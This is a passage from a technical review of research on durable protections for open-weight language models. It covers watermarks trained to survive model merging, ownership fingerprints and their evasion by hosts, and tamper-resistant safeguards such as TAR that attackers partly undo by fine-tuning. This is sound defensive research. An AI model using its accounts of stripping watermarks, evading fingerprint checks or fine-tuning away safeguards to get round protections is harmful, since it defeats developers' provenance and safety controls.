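In some ways this test is kinder to the watermark than a merge with the original model. If W is the watermarked release, and the two kinds of fine-tuning changed its weights by d_maths and d_German, a linear merge gives

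θ_merged = W + α d_maths + (1 − α) d_German

The merge leaves all of W in place and shrinks the changes that damaged the watermark, so we might expect detection to rise above that of either expert. It clearly did in 26 of the 27 settings with MAT, but in only three with ordinary distillation, all of them German text under TIES. On mathematics text, SLERP merges of the ordinary experts scored 8% to 12%, although the experts alone scored 21% and 25%. The formula doesn't explain this loss. Perhaps the two sets of changes do more damage together than separately, and MAT makes the watermark less sensitive to the combination.

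Under linear merging and SLERP, the watermark in German text became easier to detect as the German expert's share grew. This is also hard to explain, because when each expert was used alone, the watermark was harder to detect in the German expert's German text than in the other expert's.

### Other merges and the original model as a stand-in

Users also merge an expert with the model it came from, to restore skills that the expert lost in fine-tuning. MAT did better than ordinary distillation in these merges too, especially on the expert's own subject. It also did better when Scharff and colleagues merged the mathematics and German experts and then merged the result with the French expert.

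Repeated merges take time to test because they require fine-tuning the experts first. Scharff and colleagues therefore asked whether a single merge with the unwatermarked original could serve as a worst case. They compared it with a two-stage merge, in which they merged the watermarked release with an expert and then merged the result with an expert again. The release had the same share of the final weights in both tests. For example, two equal merges leave it a share of 0.25, so they compared those with a single merge with the original at α = 0.25.

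The original model has no watermark, while the experts in the two-stage merge retain some of theirs, so the merge with the original should give the lower score. Under SLERP, it did in 93% of the settings tested, and all the exceptions involved mathematics text. Scharff and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the mathematics expert's answers more predictable, which left less room for a watermark.

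Under TIES, the stand-in failed completely. This table shows TPR@1%FPR at α = 0.5:

| Text | Two-stage merge, ordinary | Two-stage merge, MAT | Merge with original, ordinary | Merge with original, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.0 | 42.0 | 79.7 | 90.0 |
| German | 9.9 | 40.1 | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| Mathematics | 5.7 | 34.7 | 70.0 | 87.7 |

MAT keeps about 90% detection in TIES merges with the original model but only 35% to 42% in a merge of the kind users make, so a developer who tested only the former would overestimate how well the watermark survives. Scharff and colleagues attribute the high scores to TIES keeping the largest changes to the weights instead of averaging them. Merging with the original is a useful quick check for linear merging and SLERP, but the exceptions show that even with these methods, other merges can reduce detection further.

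MAT also helped when the merge partner was a public fine-tune that was not derived from the watermarked release. Across three such models (FuseChat, OpenMath and Tulu), TIES merges scored roughly 70% to 86% with MAT and 40% to 76% without it. Under linear merging and SLERP, the watermark stayed detectable at smaller shares of the watermarked model with MAT than without it.

### Other watermarks and another model

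Scharff and colleagues repeated the training with two watermarks, AAR and KTH, that work differently from the red-green scheme. AAR uses a key and the preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random score r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. This favours tokens that are both likely and high-scoring. KTH chooses tokens similarly but takes its scores from a fixed secret sequence instead of the preceding tokens.

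The results for English text were much more striking than those for merged experts. "After" means after an equal merge with the unwatermarked original.

| Watermark | Before, ordinary | Before, MAT | After, ordinary | After, MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAR | 87.7% | 84.7% | about 7% | about 88% |
| KTH | 89.7% | 88.5% | about 2% | about 87% |

MAT preserved almost all of KTH, the watermark that nearly disappeared in the opening example. The protection weakened as the original model's share of the merge grew. MAT kept AAR detectable down to α = 0.3 and KTH down to α = 0.4.

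The gains for the red-green watermark were more modest on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from Alibaba. Scharff and colleagues reused the Llama settings and merged the model with its unwatermarked original under SLERP. MAT raised detection from 58.4% to 78.4% at α = 0.7, from 27.4% to 44.8% at α = 0.5, and from 9.0% to 13.8% at α = 0.3. Settings tuned for Qwen might improve these figures, but with the Llama settings an equal merge still leaves more than half the texts undetected.

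### GaussMark under merging

GaussMark also loses much of its signal in a merge. In the original method, Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add random noise ξ with standard deviation σ to the weights of a single layer. To test a text, they calculate g, the gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to those weights in the original model. This gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would make the text more likely. The detector measures how well it lines up with the secret noise:

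ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

For text unrelated to the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. An equal linear merge with the original model halves the noise without changing its direction.

Scharff and colleagues detected about 89% of GaussMark texts before merging. If the scores vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 3.55 would produce that rate. As a rough estimate, halving the mean to 1.78 would reduce detection to 29%. In the experiment, an equal SLERP merge reduced it to about 34%.

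Ordinary distilled AAR and KTH began with similar detection rates but fell to 7% and 2%. Their detectors work differently, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that halving the weight change in a distilled watermark removes more than half of the signal in the text, which may be why MAT has so much signal to recover.

Scharff and colleagues did not train GaussMark against merging. They note that this would require calculating gradients through the detector, which itself uses a gradient. *MarkTune* suggests a possible way around this. It strengthens GaussMark with reinforcement learning, which trains the model to favor texts that the detector scores highly, so the developer needs only the detector's score. MarkTune does not simulate merges, yet its watermark had a 58.4% detection rate after an equal SLERP merge on Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for MAT on Qwen-2.5-3B. The models and test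 settings differ, so these results do not rank the methods, but they suggest that a good watermark can compete with MAT without merge training.

### Is the watermark simply stronger?

A developer can make almost any watermark last longer by making it stronger, but this makes the text less natural. Scharff and colleagues argue that MAT's advantage does not come from a stronger watermark, because the two methods have similar detection rates before merging. This argument is weak for the red-green watermark because both rates are close to 100%, so a stronger watermark would have a higher z-score but could hardly have a higher detection rate. The text-quality figures are therefore more informative.

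| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before merging | Original | Watermarking code | Ordinary distillation | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR@1%FPR, English | – | 100.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| TPR@1%FPR, German | – | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| TPR@1%FPR, mathematics | – | 100.0 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| Perplexity, English | 3.81 | 5.65 | 5.39 | 5.69 |
| Perplexity, German | 3.98 | 5.68 | 5.66 | 5.59 |
| Perplexity, French | 4.55 | 5.59 | 5.93 | 5.46 |

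MAT's perplexity is 0.30 higher than ordinary distillation's in English, but lower in German and French. A small rise in perplexity can accompany a large gain in durability. In experiments with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Scharff and colleagues varied the strength δ while keeping MAT's other settings fixed. Raising δ from 2.0 to 2.3 increased perplexity by only 0.26 and detection before merging by 0.3 points, but it increased detection after an equal linear merge by 20 points, from 60.3% to 80.3%.

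The restriction to the 100 highest-ranked tokens also complicates the comparison. On the smaller model, using 100 tokens instead of 500 lowered perplexity from 6.45 to 5.90 and detection after merging from 67.0% to 60.0%. So the restriction doesn't explain MAT's durability, but it does make MAT's writing look better than merge training alone would. A somewhat stronger watermark could therefore account for part of the English gain.

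A larger unmerged watermark is unlikely to account for all of MAT's gains. The earlier toy calculation predicted that training over this range of α would make the unmerged watermark 49% too large. On the smaller model, raising δ by 35%, from 2.0 to 2.7, increased perplexity by 1.57, so a 49% overshoot should raise MAT's perplexity well above the teacher's. But MAT's perplexity is within 0.13 of the teacher's in all three languages, and the token restriction probably has too small an effect to hide such a large difference.

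A cleaner test keeps the watermark strength and the token restriction fixed and changes only the merges used in training. On the smaller model, Scharff and colleagues compared three lower limits for α:

| Range of α in training | TPR@1%FPR before merging | Perplexity | TPR@1%FPR after an equal linear merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 97.7% | 6.37 | 40.3% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 97.3% | 6.46 | 54.0% |
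| 0.1 to 1 | 96.0% | 6.25 | 59.7% |

Training on harsher merges raised detection after merging by 19 points, while perplexity and detection before merging both fell slightly. A stronger watermark would normally have increased both.

The KTH results also support the claim. KTH's detection rate before merging left room for improvement, and neither version used the token restriction. MAT lowered that rate slightly, from 89.7% to 88.5%, and reduced perplexity from 6.8 to 6.2, but raised the detection rate after merging by about 85 percentage points. The AAR results are less clear because, although the detection rate before merging also fell, perplexity rose from 5.27 to 5.68 and the share of repeated three-word sequences from 7.3% to 9.3%.

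These results show that training against merging does more than strengthen the watermark, though how much more is unclear for the red-green scheme. Comparing average z-scores, which have no ceiling, would answer this better than comparing detection rates.

### Why varying α matters

In the toy calculation, training with α fixed at 0.3 would make the watermark 3.3 times its ideal size, so it would be stronger after any merge than a watermark trained on varied α.

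The real model did not behave this way. When Scharff and colleagues fixed α at 0.3, perplexity rose from 6.25 to 9.35, so the text did become much less natural. But detection was worse than with training on varied merges at every merge weight they tested, including 0.3. At α = 0.5, it was 40.0% compared with 59.7%. They attribute this to overfitting to a single merge weight. That can explain the poor results at other weights but not the poor result at 0.3, so training may also have been less stable.

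Even training on varied merges gave little protection at α = 0.1, the harshest setting included in the training, where detection was 12.7%. The toy model has the same weakness, because the best average over merges can come from failing on the hardest ones and succeeding on the rest.

### Costs to the model and the developer

Merge training caused little extra damage to the model's other abilities. Most of the loss came from adding a watermark at all:

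| Benchmark, % correct | Original | Ordinary distillation | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 61.9 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 76.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.0 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 44.0 | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The merged models' scores were also close. After an equal SLERP merge of the mathematics and German experts, the model scored 43.0% on MATH with MAT and 42.0% with ordinary distillation. On MMLU, it scored 64.8% with MAT and 65.5% with ordinary distillation. MAT therefore doesn't seem to prevent users from combining the experts' skills.

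MAT took about six hours on eight GPUs, or three times as many GPU-hours as ordinary distillation, which took about four hours on four. Some of this difference may come from the software, since the two runs divided the work among GPUs differently. About 48 GPU-hours is still little computing for a developer who can train a language model.

### How far the evidence reaches

Scharff and colleagues leave several merging methods that users might choose to future work, including DARE-TIES and methods that search for or learn the best way to combine models. DARE-TIES randomly drops some of the differences between models and scales up the rest before applying TIES. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) rates its performance as generally better than SLERP's, so users have a reason to prefer it. Scharff and colleagues also test repeated merges only two or three stages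 deep, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters.

They also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. An attacker could not easily use the merge that MAT trains against if the developer keeps the unwatermarked original private. But the attacker could fine-tune the model on ordinary text, which weakened all the other watermarks that Bakshi and colleagues tested.

In their abstract, Scharff and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is a reliable way to make watermarks more durable against post-training modifications in general, which is a broader claim than their experiments support. They trained against only one modification, merging, and used fine-tuning mainly to produce experts to merge. Xue and colleagues had already trained a watermark against fine-tuning, but even if two separately trained defences both work, that doesn't show that either one protects against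 both changes. The MAT results do show that training against linear merges makes a watermark easier to detect after several common kinds of merge, in models of up to 8 billion parameters whose users aren't trying to remove it.

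## Does the same approach work for other watermarks and for ownership fingerprints?

MAT simulates merging, the easiest modification to simulate, during training. Other researchers have trained a watermark against a simulated fine-tuning step, and have embedded fingerprints using simulated merging and fine-tuning. They mostly report gains, but several also changed the watermark or fingerprint itself, so a better score isn't always evidence that the simulation helped.

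### Rehearsing the step that erases a watermark

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRO*, rehearse fine-tuning on text in which red tokens dominate, because they found that red tokens do most to erase a distilled watermark. They generate this text by reversing the watermark's bonuses and penalties, and train the model to minimise

L_sim(θ) + β [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − ρ g/‖g‖) ]

L_sim is the usual distillation loss. L_anti is the same kind of loss for the reversed watermark, and g is its gradient. Subtracting ρ g/‖g‖ simulates one fine-tuning step of fixed length ρ towards the reversed watermark. The bracketed term measures how much the model learns from that step, and β is the weight on this term. The main experiments use ρ = 0.1 and β = 5.

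MAT and TAR measure the property on the modified model, whereas PRO penalises the attacker's progress. For a small step the bracket is roughly ρ‖g‖, so the training favours weights near which L_anti is nearly flat, and fine-tuning towards red tokens starts slowly. Xue and colleagues drop the second-derivative term from the gradient, as most developers of safeguards do. This probably matters less here than in a long simulated attack, because the step has a fixed length, which makes the dropped part of order ρ² and the remaining part of order ρ.

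However, the rehearsal is very short. A step of length 0.1, spread evenly over 8 billion weights, changes each one by about 0.000001. Users may fine-tune for thousands of steps, and PATCHER's safeguards needed simulated attacks of several hundred steps.

Xue and colleagues tested PRO on Llama-3-8B and compared it with two distilled red-green watermarks: an ordinary one, and one proposed by Gloaguen and colleagues that is confined to weights that change little during fine-tuning. The main measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one; random guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns show the share of watermarked texts that the detector catches at a 5% false-positive rate.

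| Modification | Ordinary, AUC | Stable weights, AUC | PRO, AUC | Ordinary, detected | PRO, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 96% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 91% | 94% |
| Pruning half the weights (WANDA) | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 86% | 96% |
| SLERP merge with the original, α = 0.7 | 0.924 | 0.916 | 0.962 | 65% | 83% |
| SLERP merge with the original, α = 0.5 | 0.773 | 0.799 | 0.876 | 30% | 57% |
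| SLERP merge with the original, α = 0.3 | 0.648 | 0.685 | 0.774 | 15% | 31% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 0.852 | 0.847 | 0.928 | 48% | 70% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 0.721 | 0.718 | 0.808 | 23% | 37% |
| Full fine-tuning on code, 300 steps | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 63% | 71% |
| Full fine-tuning on code, 1,500 steps | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.821 | 26% | 39% |

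PRO had a clear advantage after merging and after long fine-tuning. Quantization and pruning did little harm to any of the three, so those rows provide almost no evidence about the training. PRO's text was also more natural than the ordinary watermark's, with a perplexity of 4.2 against 4.9, so its durability did not require more distorted text.

AUC overstates how well the watermark survives. After an equal merge, PRO's AUC is 0.876, but the detector misses 43% of the watermarked texts even at a lenient 5% false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, PRO's detection rate fell to 54% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca and to 17% after 1,500. Xue and colleagues write that AUC stays at 0.80 or above under high-ratio merging, but in their own results it falls below 0.80 once the original model makes up 70% of the merge.

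### How much of the gain comes from the rehearsal

PRO also differs from the other two watermarks in using a trained pattern. The green lists of a red-green watermark are random, so the model has to memorise an arbitrary list for every preceding token. With a mild bonus of δ = 1, a distilled model learned these lists poorly, and its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the teacher. PRO replaces the lists with a small neural network that reads the preceding tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a bonus or a penalty. Xue and colleagues train this network alongside the language model, so the pattern shifts towards one the language model can learn. The owner keeps the network secret and uses it for detection.

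An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, shows how much each of the two changes contributed. After an equal merge, the ordinary watermark had an AUC of 0.773. The learnable pattern alone raised this to 0.82, and adding the perturbation training raised it to 0.87, so each change contributed about 0.05. The training barely affected the unmerged model, whose AUC stayed at 0.99 while its perplexity rose from 4.18 to 4.22.

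The benefit depends on the settings. Doubling β to 10 reduced the merged AUC to 0.84 and the unmerged AUC to 0.95. Lengthening the simulated step from 0.1 to 5 reduced the merged AUC to 0.79, worse than with no rehearsal. Making a single rehearsed step more severe evidently does not substitute for rehearsing more steps.

The ablation measures durability only after merging, although the training simulates something much closer to fine-tuning. So we don't know how much of PRO's advantage under fine-tuning comes from this training, and most of it could come from the learnable pattern instead.

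Scharff and colleagues describe their watermark as the first designed to survive merging, and credit earlier training methods for open-weight watermarks only with durability to fine-tuning. But PRO had already reported sizeable gains after merging. The claim is still defensible in a narrower sense, because PRO's loss contains no merge, even though its abstract lists merging among the changes it simulates. Including merging in training may also work better. After an equal merge with the original model, MAT kept about 87% of KTH texts detectable at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 57% at a 5% false-positive rate for PRO, although the models and watermarks were different.

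### Planting a fingerprint inside a simulated merge

Yamabe and colleagues consider an owner who has fine-tuned a public base model and wants to recognise the result after someone merges it with other models. The owner can't know which models those will be, so the base model stands in for them. With θ_b for the base model's weights and θ_o for the owner's, the simulated merge is

θ̃(α) = θ_b + α(θ_o − θ_b)

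This is the linear merge that MAT uses, with the public base as the partner. MergePrint uses it in two stages. The owner first chooses a target reply y, usually a single word such as "transformer", and searches for a prompt x that draws this reply from the merged model. The weights stay fixed during the search:

x* = the x that minimises L(y | x; θ̃(0.3)) − λ L(y | x; θ_b)

L is low when the model is likely to give the target reply. The second term, with λ = 0.001, steers the search away from prompts that also work on the base model, because the owner might use such a prompt to claim other people's models. The search also stops adjusting the prompt if the base model becomes too likely to give the target reply.

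In the second stage the owner keeps the prompt and changes the weights:

θ_o′ = the θ_o that minimises L(y | x*; θ̃(0.1))

The first stage finds a prompt that nearly works, so the second needs only 18 updates. The whole procedure takes less than ten minutes on one GPU. It changed the scores of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model built on Llama-2-7B, by an average of 0.15 percentage points across ten benchmarks. Skipping the first stage raised the average change to 0.60 points.

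Yamabe and colleagues tested the fingerprint by sending the prompt repeatedly and measuring how often the reply began with the target word. The table shows this rate after the fingerprinted model was merged with another fine-tune of the same base. Task arithmetic adds together each model's weighted differences from the base, and α is the fingerprinted model's share of the total weight. Under TIES, α is the weight given to that model's differences. Abel-7B is a mathematics model built on Mistral-7B. The first column shows an instructional fingerprint, the older kind that the owner plants by ordinary fine-tuning.

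| α | WizardMath, instructional, task arithmetic | WizardMath, MergePrint, task arithmetic | WizardMath, MergePrint, TIES | Llama-2-Chat, MergePrint, task arithmetic | Abel, MergePrint, task arithmetic | Abel, MergePrint, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
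| 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With task arithmetic merging, the fingerprint usually worked even when the owner's model made up only 10% of the merge, and it worked every time at 30% and above.

MergePrint's specially chosen prompt could explain some of its advantage over the instructional fingerprint, but the simulated merge clearly matters too. When Yamabe and colleagues trained the weights at larger values of α, the fingerprint became vulnerable to merges in which the owner's model had a small share. Training at a single harsh merge weight works for a fingerprint because making the signal stronger than necessary does little harm, although it made MAT's watermark worse.

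The Abel results under TIES are the main failure. Yamabe and colleagues argue that the merge itself failed, because the merged model was poor at mathematics and a thief has no use for a stolen model that has lost its skills. That explains part of the pattern, since at α = 0.5 the merged model solved only 6% of the mathematics problems. But at α = 0.3 the fingerprint was already gone, even though the model still solved 20% of the problems and answered 70% of the Japanese questions that its other parent was good at. In a variant that combines TIES with DARE, the fingerprint worked perfectly at α = 0.1, although the model solved just 6% of the problems. So whether the fingerprint survives does not depend simply on how well the merged model keeps the skills of the owner's model.

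TIES also caused problems in a larger merge. The WizardMath fingerprint generally survived as Yamabe and colleagues merged in more models in equal shares, up to seven in all, but under TIES it disappeared when they added Swallow-7B, a Japanese model. The simulated merge scales all of the owner's changes by the same factor, while TIES drops small changes and resolves conflicts between models, so there is no particular reason to expect a fingerprint trained only on the simulated merge to survive TIES.

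The choice of reply also affects whether a fingerprint survives merging. In equal merges, single-word replies worked every time in the main comparison, ten-word sentences worked 66% of the time, and random strings never worked. When the owner planted 20 single-word fingerprints in one model, 17 survived an equal merge almost perfectly and three mostly or entirely failed. These tests all used models of about 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 or soon after, and every merge partner descended from the same base model.

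### Rehearsing ordinary fine-tuning

MergePrint's fingerprint also survived three passes of fine-tuning on Alpaca, while the instructional fingerprint worked only 34% of the time after the same fine-tuning. MergePrint doesn't simulate fine-tuning, so this result provides little evidence about whether simulating it would help.

An appendix to *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* tests that more directly. The owner of a fingerprint has an easier task than the developer of a safeguard, because users don't know the secret queries and so can't aim their fine-tuning at them. The owner only has to prepare for ordinary training on unrelated data. At each step of the procedure, the owner

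1. copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for a short run on unrelated data;
2. calculates the gradient of the fingerprint loss at the current weights, g;
3. calculates the same gradient at the fine-tuned copy's weights, ĝ;
4. updates the current weights by −a g − b ĝ, where a and b are step sizes, and discards the copy.

This is the first-order method again. The first gradient plants the fingerprints and the second favours changes that keep them in place after fine-tuning.

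The experiment put 1,024 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca. The rehearsal raised the share of fingerprints that survived from 97.1% to 99.3%, so about 7 were lost instead of about 30. The average score on a set of general benchmarks rose slightly, from 58.0 to 58.7, so the rehearsal did no visible harm.

A gain of 2.2 points is small, but there was almost no room for a larger one. The baseline left out two measures the paper normally uses to protect the model's general abilities: pulling the weights back towards the original and mixing ordinary text into the training data. With those measures, the benchmark score is higher, at 61.1, but only 77% of the fingerprints persist. An owner who cares about the model's quality would want help in that setting, but the experiment doesn't test the rehearsal there. The result therefore supports the idea but doesn't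 show that it solves a problem owners have. The rehearsal also adds computation to every training step. Planting more than 30 spare fingerprints for every 100 needed would make up for the 23 lost with less computation.

### Changing the question instead of the model

An owner can also leave the model alone and look for a better question. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, search for a piece of text s that, added to a prompt p, draws a chosen reply y from the owner's model and its descendants. They choose s to maximise

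(1 / NK) Σ_i Σ_j log P(y | p, s; M_i, t_j)

M₁ to M_N are the original model and modified versions of it, such as fine-tuned or pruned copies. The templates t₁ to t_K are different chat formats.

SRAF averages over modified models, as modification-adversarial training does, but it changes only s and leaves every model's weights as they were. It finds quirks that the model already had and that its descendants happen to share. Because SRAF adds no property to the model and makes none more durable, it isn't evidence that modification-adversarial training works.

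The results from Wang and colleagues still help show which changes to simulate. When they searched for queries using only Llama-2-7B, Vicuna, a fine-tuned descendant, gave the right reply 14% of the time. Adding one modified model to the search raised this to an average of 31%. Adding a second chat template instead, with no modified model, raised it to 34%. The best combination, a heavily pruned model and two templates, reached 56%.

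Queries optimised on a single fine-tuned model did not work reliably on others. Those that Wang and colleagues optimised on Llama-2 and a finance model worked 94% of the time on that finance model but only 4% of the time on CodeLlama, a programming model. Models closer to the original were not always more useful to include in the search. WizardMath's weights are very close to Llama-2's, but including it helped far less with other fine-tuned models than including the pruned model, whose weights are much less similar. The same might not hold when the developer trains weights, but these results are a reason not to assume that training against one convenient modification prepares a model for others.

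### When a surviving fingerprint fails to identify the model

Tests with merging and fine-tuning show whether a fingerprint remains in the weights, but an owner also needs to get a recognisable answer from a service that someone else controls. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten published schemes against a host who has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works but not its secrets. The host wants to defeat the owner's check while still giving customers useful answers. One of the ten schemes, scalable fingerprints, came from work that Nasery also led.

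The host evaded every check for eight of the ten schemes, including MergePrint and the scalable fingerprints. Evasion reduced the model's measured usefulness by less than 5% for the scalable fingerprints and not at all for MergePrint. The host evaded the checks while running the service and did not have to remove anything from the weights. A fingerprint can therefore survive every change to the weights and still be useless to its owner.

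These results are consistent with the merging experiments. Someone who merges a fingerprinted model into their own without thinking about the licence will probably leave MergePrint's fingerprint working, so the owner can still recognise the model. The failure arises when the host expects to be checked. However, MergePrint's stated purpose includes detecting malicious merging, and a thief who merges models to hide their origin may well take further precautions.

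Training against more weight changes would not close this gap. Nasery and colleagues warn that making a planted reply less conspicuous can also make it easier for ordinary fine-tuning to erase. They recommend that owners stop relying on the model to repeat a memorised answer exactly. Gloaguen and colleagues' semantically conditioned fingerprint, which puts a statistical watermark in the model's answers on a chosen subject, held up best. The host evaded 65% of those checks while losing about 8% of the model's usefulness, but an owner who sends several queries can combine the evidence from all of them.

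## Can training against simulated fine-tuning preserve a safeguard?

An owner can keep a fingerprint's queries secret, so users don't know what to remove. Developers can't protect a safeguard this way, because anyone who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model knows what kind of data to train it on. Several groups have tried to prepare models for this training by simulating it. In their own tests, the approach often works against attacks of limited length, but the damage to the model's other abilities ranges from negligible to severe.

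### Blocking one task in a small model

Henderson and colleagues called their 2023 method meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. Their standard for success was that downloading the model should give an attacker no advantage over starting from random weights. For an attacker with n examples of the harmful task, that advantage is

E_n = max over f of M(f(θ, D_n)) − max over f of M(f(θ_r, D_n))

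Here θ is the released model, θ_r is a model with random weights, D_n is the set of examples, f is a fine-tuning procedure, and M is the resulting performance on the harmful task. The developer wants E_n to be zero or less. Both models are fine-tuned with the best procedure the attacker can find, since almost any defence looks effective against a badly tuned attack.

The harmful task was identifying a person's gender from a biography. Henderson and colleagues first replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because with the original pronouns even a random model learned the task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. A trained model therefore had little advantage over a random one for the safeguard to remove.

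They then trained BERT-tiny for 50,000 updates against a simulated attacker with its own output layer and learning rate, which the training also adjusted to make the attack stronger. The loss was the model's error at identifying professions minus the attacker's average error over the simulated steps.

In the final test, the attacker had 50 attempts to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. The attacker could tune these settings on the data used for scoring, which made the test harder for the defence. The defence still worked, however many examples the attacker had. The model also learned to identify professions from fewer examples than an ordinary BERT-tiny, although MLAC had already trained it on that task.

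This was a strong result for a very narrow problem. The developer knew the harmful task in advance and had data for it, and the task had only two possible answers. Henderson and colleagues did not test whether honest users could still fine-tune the model for unrelated tasks.

### How TAR trains a safeguard

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, applies the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The main experiments use TAR to try to suppress the model's knowledge of subjects that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. They measure this knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on expert knowledge closely related to the dangerous knowledge.

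For biology, they train the model as follows:

1. Install an initial safeguard. They assign each token a fixed random vector and train the model's activations on hazardous text to point towards these vectors, while continuing ordinary training on harmless text.
2. Copy the weights and attack the copy with 64 steps of full fine-tuning. The attack uses hazardous biology text, or harmless text followed by hazardous text, at one of two learning rates.
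3. At several points during the attack, give the copy hazardous text that the attacker did not train on. The loss is low if the copy is very uncertain about the next token.
4. Calculate a retain loss for the unattacked model on harmless text. This combines its ordinary prediction loss with a penalty for letting its activations drift from those of the starting model.
5. Update the unattacked model, giving the loss from step 3 four times the weight of the retain loss, and discard the copy.

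They repeat steps 2 to 5 for 750 updates, which adds up to about 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning.

### Why uncertainty works better than error

The obvious loss for step 3 is the attacker's own with the sign reversed. The attacker's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, and the developer could train the model to make this as large as possible. In TAR's experiments, this raised the attacker's loss for only the first few steps of fine-tuning.

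The likely reason is that a model can have a high loss without losing what it learned. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a model that gives each one the same probability has a loss of log 128,256, or about 11.8. A model that gives almost all the probability to a wrong token can have an even higher loss. But to avoid the correct token reliably, a model must still have the information needed to identify it, and a little fine-tuning can put that information back to use. For example, a model that reverses every correct answer in a two-answer task still has the information needed to answer correctly.

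TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so the model can't increase it by confidently choosing wrong tokens. The simulated attacker still minimises the ordinary loss, and only the developer's loss changes.

The lack of an upper limit on −log p may also contribute. If a developer averages the loss over a whole attack, a few very large values near the start can produce an excellent average. But this can't be the full explanation, because the TAR paper capped the loss in its comparison and the attacker still recovered quickly.

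With an entropy objective, the protection could last beyond the 64 fine-tuning steps simulated in training. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps. When the same attack was used against LLMU, a method that removes knowledge without simulating attacks, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to reach the range where hazardous knowledge usually returns.

### What TAR achieved

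The table shows accuracy on the hazardous subject and on a general-knowledge exam that leaves out related subjects. Random guessing would score 25%. TAR's developers built "Adapted MLAC", a version of Henderson and colleagues' method for Llama 3 that uses the capped loss. Scores after attack are averages over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
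|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous subject, original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| Hazardous subject, TAR before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| Hazardous subject, TAR after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Hazardous subject, adapted MLAC after attack | 50.6 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR before attack | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| General knowledge, adapted MLAC before attack | 49.1 | 47.8 | 36.0 |

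Biology is the most informative column because the original model scored highest on it. After attack, the TAR model kept 22% of the original model's lead over guessing. In an earlier round of mostly longer attacks, TAR kept 14%, while RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text but doesn't simulate an attack, kept 72%, with an average accuracy of 57.7%.

The average depends heavily on which attacks the developers chose. They varied the optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule, but 20 of the 26 biology attacks used the same collection of hazardous text as most of the simulated attacks. Only two used hazardous text from a collection that TAR had not trained on. The average also hides the attacks against which the safeguard failed, including both that used LoRA.

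The developers also tested the initial safeguard and the simulated attacks separately:

| Biology | General knowledge | Hazardous subject, before attack | Hazardous subject, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Almost all the durability came from the simulated attacks. Without the initial safeguard, though, the model scored 47.3% on hazardous biology before any attack, and the average attack lowered that score. Someone who wanted that knowledge would do better to question the model without modifying it. The initial safeguard closes this loophole but reduces general knowledge by another 7.8 points.

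### Refusal gained much less

To protect refusals, TAR simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful answers. It then applies a loss based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model to favour one answer over another. This loss is low if the attacked copy favours a refusal over a harmful answer to the same request.

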